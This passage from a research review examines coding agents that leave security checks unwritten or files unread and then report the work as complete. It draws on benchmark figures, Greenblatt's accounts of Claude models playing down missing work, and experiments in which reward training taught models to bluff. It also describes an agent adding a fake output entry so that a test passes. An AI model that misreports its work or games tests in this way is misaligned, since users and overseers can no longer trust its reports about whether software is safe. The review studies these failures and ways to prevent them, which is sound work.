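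Agents that left files unread missed more of the defects the researchers had planted, such as an endpoint that handled several accounts at once but checked authorization only for the first. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users at least knew the review was partial.

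Smyth and colleagues also required six of the models to share the work with subagents, which are agents that the main one starts and directs. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

These rates may not be typical. The benchmark has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may bias the results against that family of models.

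### One researcher's experience with Claude

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes his own experience working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 up to April 2026. On large tasks, the models were most likely to skip parts that were trickier and whose completion was not immediately apparent. They often described at length what they had done but played down or left out what was missing. When Greenblatt asked whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

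In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start other work while it waits for something to finish, and to allow interruptions at several points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model added no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, the model said it had not.

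Greenblatt's account is useful as detailed expert testimony, but it doesn't establish how common the behaviour is in general. He often gave the models unusually hard tasks and ran them for long periods without supervision, and he expects the behaviour to be much less common in ordinary programming with frequent human contact. Other evidence also suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation. The audited applications lacked protections that would have taken a line or two of code, and opening another file in OverclaimBench is tedious but not hard. In both cases, a user would not easily notice the missing work.

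### Reports on newer models

Newer models do much better on at least one test of honest reporting. In the test, from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete OverclaimBench runs. One possible reason is that an unopened file, unlike a failing test, leaves no error message in the record, so an agent has to compare the request with its own actions to notice the gap. An agent that leaves out a login check may overlook the omission for the same reason.

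The same system card reviews problems in real use, drawing on 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, the restricted-access counterpart of Fable 5. According to the summary of this review in *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The summary gives no rate for either behaviour.

Honesty has not improved with every model. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, a later model, describes it as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". This finding concerns instructions to assert something the model knows to be false, so it is weak evidence about the reports agents write without such pressure.

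### Rewards for apparent completion

Many agents use models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a test suite, another model or a person. If it can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, both get the same score. The unfinished version takes less effort, and disclosing the gap could lower the score. Training could therefore teach a model to leave out hard-to-check work and not mention it.

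Greenblatt suspects that the behavior comes from habits that scored well in training, combined with motivated reasoning, and considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. This hypothesis doesn't require the model to plan a deception.

An experiment shows that rewards can have this effect. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a program was correct. A verdict of "correct" always earned a reward b, even if the program had a bug. A verdict of "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail, which it managed with probability p. On a buggy program, the choice is then:

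```
average reward for reporting the bug = p × r
reward for calling the program correct = b
reporting the bug pays more when p × r > b
```

One model had p = 0.735 before this training. With r = 1, calling a buggy program correct earned a higher average reward whenever b was above 0.735.

The training results largely followed this rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Whenever honesty earned more reward at the start, the model's honesty had not collapsed by the end of training. When honesty earned clearly less, the model usually learned to bluff. Some runs where it earned only slightly less recovered because the model became better at proving its honest answers. On one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the truth from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped reporting it.

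Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded an unchecked answer, and their models gave single verdicts rather than reports on long programming tasks. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it shaped commercial coding agents.

There is more direct evidence for OpenAI's o3. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. This explanation deserves considerable weight because OpenAI had access to the training process and the explanation reflects badly on its own methods. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may not have carried over to long reviews, or something else may have caused the misleading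 ones.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn to make false reports even if no grader ever rewarded one. If the model always finished its training tasks before reporting completion, training would not have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. The model might learn to report completion rather than to finish the work, and the difference would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks. Their study did not test either explanation.

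Tang and colleagues offer a related explanation for their trend. Rewards may favour code that passes tests, while honest reporting is harder to measure. But the models, tools and mix of sessions all changed over the same period, so the trend can't establish the cause.

### Lost context, honest error and requirements never noticed

An agent can also give a false report because it lost track of the request. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.5 stop early most often when it was near the limit on how much text it could process at once. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its larger limit. Training could still explain some of the early stopping, if running out of space during training led to low scores.

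In OverclaimBench, a shortage of context space can't account for most of the unread files. All five collections of files fit within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models, and four took up no more than 27% of the smallest window. An agent can still lose track of what it has read long before it runs out of space.

In the real sessions, Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all breakdowns to lost context. This is weak evidence against lost context as the explanation, because they could not determine the cause of 48.17% of the self-reporting problems.

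Many of the claims that Yang and colleagues examined are consistent with honest error. In one session, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. The agent had drawn too broad a conclusion from a real result, and the case can be explained without assuming that it meant to hide anything.

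Smyth and colleagues found a similar mistake when they asked a model to approve a single mathematical proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly, approved the proof and claimed to have checked every line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. An agent could likewise recognise a standard login system and report that it protects every connection.

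The simplest alternative explanation is that the agent never noticed the requirement. If it never considered login on the WebSocket, it has no gap to disclose, and its report that login is finished may be sincere. This is the first of the four explanations for an omission given at the start, and it accounts for the report without further assumptions.

Training rewards could also contribute to honest errors and unnoticed requirements. An agent that has learned to stop early will do fewer of the checks that could reveal a gap, so it might never detect that its report was wrong. Greenblatt noticed that the models tended to avoid testing a whole program and instead ran narrow tests that were likely to pass.

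### What an admission can prove

If an agent promptly admits that it skipped something when a user asks a question such as "Did you complete everything?", the admission doesn't show that the agent had taken the omission into account when it wrote its report. The question makes the agent compare the request with the work, possibly for the first time, and the session record contains everything it needs to answer correctly.

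The question also suggests that something is wrong. Greenblatt found that asking a model to look for issues could lead it to assume there must be one, so an admission may partly reflect agreement with the user's apparent suspicion. Yang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they also checked the admitted claims against the records. That check shows that the claims were unfaithful, but not that the agents knew it at the time.

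A model's explanation of its motives is even weaker evidence. In one exchange, Opus 4.5 agreed that it had invented a time limit as an excuse to stop. Greenblatt doubts that the model had enough access to its earlier processing for its answer to be much more informative than another model's reading of the transcript.

A researcher could test an admission by giving the same record and question to a session that took no part in the work. If that session identified the same gap, the original agent's answer would not demonstrate any special knowledge of its earlier reasoning. Asking about finished work as well would show how often the model admits to gaps that don't exist.

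Records from before an agent's final report are better evidence of what it knew and planned than the report itself. Examples include the sessions in which Deng and colleagues found that an agent had recognised a risk, and the plan in *Building to the Test* to build only what the tests could observe. Greenblatt describes a model that ran a script to set up new machines, received error messages and reported that the task was done. The model had the error messages before it wrote its report, so it could have disclosed the failure, but the record doesn't show whether it chose to leave them out or failed to recognise that they mattered.

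## Attempts to prevent or catch the omissions

An agent's report may not reveal a missing check, so developers need other ways to prevent or catch the omission. Researchers have tried changing the request, the model's training, the tests and the review.

### Supplying security requirements with the request

Naming a type of weakness barely helped in the SusVibes experiments. Andročec's explicit security requirements roughly halved the number of flaws, but somebody has to write them. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) tested a server that selects requirements automatically by matching terms in the task description to a catalogue. It returns the requirements that seem to apply, but no code.

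Claude Code with Opus 4.7 wrote 59 short Python programs from the DualGauge benchmark, once with the server and once without. With the server's requirements, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 (44%) to 46 (78%), while the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed all tests of both kinds rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

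Farinha also used BaxBench, which runs functional tests and real attacks against web applications. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 applications under each of three prompts. The first prompt had no security reminder, the second included requirements from the server, and the third named the exact weaknesses that the attacks would test.

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Share of working applications that were secure |
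|---|---|---|---|
| No security reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the server | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Reminder naming the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The rise from 65% to 86% comes mostly from having five fewer working applications. The requirements produced only one more application that was both working and secure. In two further runs, where an agent wrote the applications, the requirements slightly reduced the number that were both working and secure, from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16.

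Six applications that worked without a reminder failed their functional tests with the requirements. Two had ordinary coding errors, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed:

- One refused to start with the benchmark's 11-character secret.
- One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a login request with a field that the specification didn't list.
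- One rejected a request that didn't declare its content type.

The password failure is a fault in the test. Rejecting an unlisted field is more debatable, because it could also break a real client. When Farinha reran the agents' code with more realistic passwords, secrets and card numbers, the requirements did better than no reminder in one framework (20 to 17) and tied in the other. Farinha chose those values after seeing the original results, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

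The gain from the reminder is partly an artefact, because the reminder lists the same weaknesses that the attacks test. In one scenario, an attacker could supply a search pattern that takes the server a very long time to process. The application failed this test when written with the server's 41 requirements, which didn't mention the problem, and passed when written with the reminder, which did. Of the 28 applications written with the requirements, 16 contained code to limit requests or resource use, compared with none under the other two prompts, but no test checked for it. Farinha identified this code by text search, which can't show whether it works. The agents in DryRun's audit also wrote rate limiters, but never attached them.

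A prompt may provide most of the benefit without naming the exact weaknesses. In BaxBench's published results for the same model, a general instruction to follow security best practices raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 56% to 66%, and naming the tested weaknesses raised it to 69%.

The study also found security tests that passed when they should not have. DualGauge uses a language model to judge test results. For two tasks, the program did not run as the test intended, but the judge marked every security test as passed after reading the code. Another test checked for endless loops by requesting an enormous Fibonacci number. The program written without the requirements ran until the test stopped it after 60 seconds, and the judge marked that test as passed too. Farinha did not check whether the judge was too lenient in passing tests, so the rise from 44%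 to 78% is less certain than a result from real attacks would be.

Farinha designed the catalogue and the server, and adjusted the agent's instructions during trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks. The study is reasonable evidence that explicit requirements lead agents to add more protections, but not that they produce more software that both works and is secure.

Existing code can also weaken the effect of a request. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a general security reminder increased the share of secure code, but agents still wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. They identified the relevant defect in at least 64.2% of cases and still implemented the vulnerable pattern. When researchers asked them separately, the agents gave the existing code's style as a primary reason. An agent that adds a chat feature to the racing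 game might therefore copy the open WebSocket already there.

### Training on tests made from past vulnerabilities

Training agents to add protections habitually would help even when the user doesn't know what to ask for. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the training tasks in *AuraForge* the same way as those in SusVibes, which some of them had helped create. Agents had to rebuild features that once had vulnerabilities.

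Many past repairs came without good security tests, so AuraForge writes its own in two stages:

1. One agent reads the public record of the vulnerability but can't see the project. It describes what an attacker could do, what must never happen, and the different ways to attempt the attack. It deliberately names no defences.
2. A second agent works inside the vulnerable version of the project and writes tests that attempt each attack and check whether it has its harmful effect.

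The system then runs the tests on the vulnerable and repaired versions. It accepts them only if both runs finish without errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version but passes on the repaired one.

An example from Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, shows why the tests try several attackers. When someone logs in through their company and the email address matches an existing account, Sentry asks whether to link the two. It should link them only if the person confirming is already logged in to that account. Four solutions by agents used a weaker check:

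```
AGENTS' CHECK
if somebody is logged in, link the account

CORRECT CHECK
if the logged-in user owns the account, link it
```

The project's own test tried to confirm the link without logging in, so all four solutions passed. AuraForge's tests also tried to confirm it while logged in as a different user, and all four failed because this user could take over the victim's account.

The team ran AuraForge's tests and human-written tests on 2,450 working solutions. AuraForge's tests rejected 98.6% of the vulnerable solutions, and the human-written tests rejected 98.3%. However, the human-written tests also rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, often because they required a detail of the original repair, such as particular words in an error message. AuraForge's tests rejected 2.8% of the secure solutions. When both suites gave the same result, the team treated it as correct, so the comparison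 can't reveal a flaw that both missed.

To create training data, the team ran a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the tasks and kept the sessions that produced working and secure code. Some of the prompts in those sessions included a security hint, which the team deleted before training. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, therefore learned from examples in which an agent added protections that the prompt no longer mentioned.

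| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Python: working | Python: working and secure | JavaScript and TypeScript: working | JavaScript and TypeScript: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Trained with human-written tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Trained with AuraForge's tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

Training clearly improved the model, but how much the security tests contributed is less certain. On the 186 Python tasks, working solutions rose from 24 to 52, and those that were also secure rose from about 4 to 11, so the secure share of working solutions grew only from about a sixth to a fifth. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a version on sessions selected only for working code. Such a version might have gained much of the same benefit by imitating a stronger model.

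Training on AuraForge's tests produced only two more secure solutions in each language group than training on human-written tests. The difference may also reflect the amount of training data, because AuraForge's tests covered 679 tasks and the human-written ones covered 431. Even after training, the small model produced far fewer secure solutions than GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced secure solutions for 21.5% of the Python tasks.

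### Fixing the tests before the code exists

Sion and April's verifier wrote its first tests before seeing the code. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, went further and fixed the tests before any code existed:

1. Their system, SecGent, retrieves the five entries in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses that seem most relevant to the task.
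2. A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test, which then stay fixed.
3. A coding agent sees the weaknesses but not the tests, and writes the program.
4. If a test fails, the coding agent sees the error and has up to two attempts at a repair.
5. SecGent keeps a repair only if it makes a failing test pass and doesn't make a passing test fail.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was tested on 119 small programming tasks. With a plain prompt, 81.2% of its programs both worked and were secure, compared with 92.1% with SecGent. The rate with SecGent was already 89.4% before any repairs, so most of the gain came from the prompt, including its weakness descriptions, rather than from test feedback.

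Across five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs. According to the benchmark's own tests, 71 of them turned a failing program into a working, secure one, while 11 did the reverse. In 66 of those 71, the original program didn't work. Only 10 repairs improved security without improving function. The feedback was therefore much more useful for fixing broken programs than for finding missing protections in working ones.

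A test locked in advance can still be wrong. One task was to list the contents of a directory, but the generated test also expected the directory's own name in the output. The original program was correct, so it failed this test. The agent then added a made-up entry to the list, and the program passed the test but gave the wrong output. Al Mamun and Uddin didn't compare locked tests with tests written after the code, so the benefit of locking them early remains unmeasured.

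Feedback also can't help if no test fails. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* reports that only 21 of 110 first attempts in one set led to any feedback. Some of the other programs still failed hidden attacks.

### Recreating failures to check the tests

A developer can check whether a test works by deliberately causing the problem it should catch. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a healthcare platform. The operator could not review all the code and did not trust a test just because it passed, so they recreated specific failures and confirmed that the corresponding tests failed.

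For the racing game, this would mean removing the WebSocket's token check, running the tests, and restoring the check after the no-token test fails. If that test still passes, it is not testing the check. Like mutation testing, this method can't reveal that a check was never written.

The platform's other safeguards also gave false reassurance. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. In the 28-case example, if the three tests of refusals on the WebSocket stopped running and the other 25 passed, such a report would show a pass rate of 100% (25 of 25) instead of 89% (25 of 28).

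Automatic repairs can increase the harm caused by a mistaken check. One monitor treated legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the operator's checks with published security guidance that had not been used to create them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). This shows that the operator had thought of many standard risks, but not that the platform was secure. The study covers a single case with no comparison, and it relies on project records and two interviews with an operator who had a stake in the result.

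### Reviewing code by running attacks

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a second model to read the code, an easy form of review, didn't help. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 mini revised its programs over five rounds with one of four kinds of feedback. The team compared the improvement shown by each kind of feedback with the improvement on hidden tests of function and security.

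| Source of feedback | Improvement it reported | Improvement on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the running program, with a verifier to judge what happened | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Static analysis | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model that read the source code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| A model that wrote attack tests and their expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The model that read the code approved more programs after each set of revisions, but the programs did no better on the hidden tests. This is probably because judging code means predicting everything it might do, while judging a record of an attack means deciding whether one outcome was harmful. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 judged 88% of attack records correctly but only 61% of source code samples.

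The benefit was smaller for agents working on whole projects. On SusVibes, feedback from attacks raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure by 3 to 5 percentage points, for example from 20.3% to 25.3% with GPT-5.4. The system attacks only the functions, methods and classes that the agent has changed. If the agent never touched the open WebSocket's handler, the system would not attack that handler directly.

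### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Adding reviewers can leave it unclear who is responsible for the whole system's safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on two programming tasks, using five Claude models. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so agents had to choose between cost and safety, which was scored as the share of sepsis cases caught. The other task was to build a news recommender, which involved a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

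The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

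The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the finished system's safety and could change any file. Combining the lead with a written specification worked most reliably. The lead alone helped greatly on the sepsis program but made no clear difference on the recommender.

Reviews by the manager, another coder or a dedicated agent were all unreliable, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. In the failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed, reviewing agents had also missed most of the flaws.

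On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, notice missed cases and try to fix the problem. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because each coder concentrated on an assigned part and left the overall result to others. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviours accounted for 16%. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so neither percentage proves what caused the difference.

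A login check could likewise be left out because neither of two coders was assigned it. But the agents in this study knew about the safety goal and had to weigh it against cost, while an agent that leaves a WebSocket without a login check may never have considered the requirement. The study is therefore only indirect evidence that a safety lead would catch that omission.

### Closing the open WebSocket

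These studies did not test a complete procedure for preventing an unauthenticated WebSocket. The steps below combine their results with engineering judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| State who may connect and what they may do | Measured on other tasks: explicit requirements improved security, sometimes at the cost of function |
| List every entry point | Engineering judgement |
| Refuse access by default | Engineering judgement |
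| Test a caller without a token | Partly measured: showing agents security tests usually helped, but no study isolated this test |
| Have someone other than the builder check | Measured on other tasks, with mixed results |

**State the rule.** A general tool can't know who should be able to watch or play a match. As *ABSENTIA* (2026) explains, access-control flaws are hard to find in source code because the correct rule depends on the application. For the game, the request could say:

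```
Only a logged-in player in a match may connect to it or receive its moves.
A player may send moves only as themselves.
Refuse everyone else, on ordinary requests and WebSockets alike.
```

*Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) gives a useful standard for the check itself. The check must apply to the authenticated caller and the specific object they requested, be strong enough for the action, and end the request if it fails. A server that calls `check_token` and ignores the result does not meet the last condition.

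The developer should list every way into the running server, including WebSocket upgrades, and confirm for each one that the check runs before the server gives access.

**Refuse by default.** If the server has no rule for an entry point, it should refuse the caller. This constructed sketch applies one policy to both kinds of connection:

```
when the server starts:
    stop if any entry point, including a WebSocket, has no access rule

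on an ordinary request or WebSocket upgrade:
    find the access rule for this entry point
    if there is no rule, or the caller does not satisfy it, refuse
    otherwise, run the handler
```

When Vinext failed to find a login check, it let the request through. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a tool for recording AI agents' work that takes the safer approach of refusing any route missing from its access table. A test also stops the build if a route has no classification. But the tool's WebSocket routes are outside that table and rely on their own token check, so a new WebSocket route would need separate attention even though the project refuses by default.

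The test suite should include a caller without a token, but the Sentry case shows that this test is not enough alone, so the suite should cover all three WebSocket refusals from the 28-case example. The developer should then confirm that these tests fail when the check is removed and that the test report shows any that didn't run.

**Someone other than the builder should check the work.** This could be a person or a separate agent that receives the rule and the list of entry points and tries to break in to the running game. FaithDetector can't replace this check because it checks only the claims in the builder's message. The checker should have the authority to delay the release. But a person should confirm that a failing test is correct before anyone changes the code to satisfy it, since the tests from Sion and April's verifier would often have blocked correct programs.
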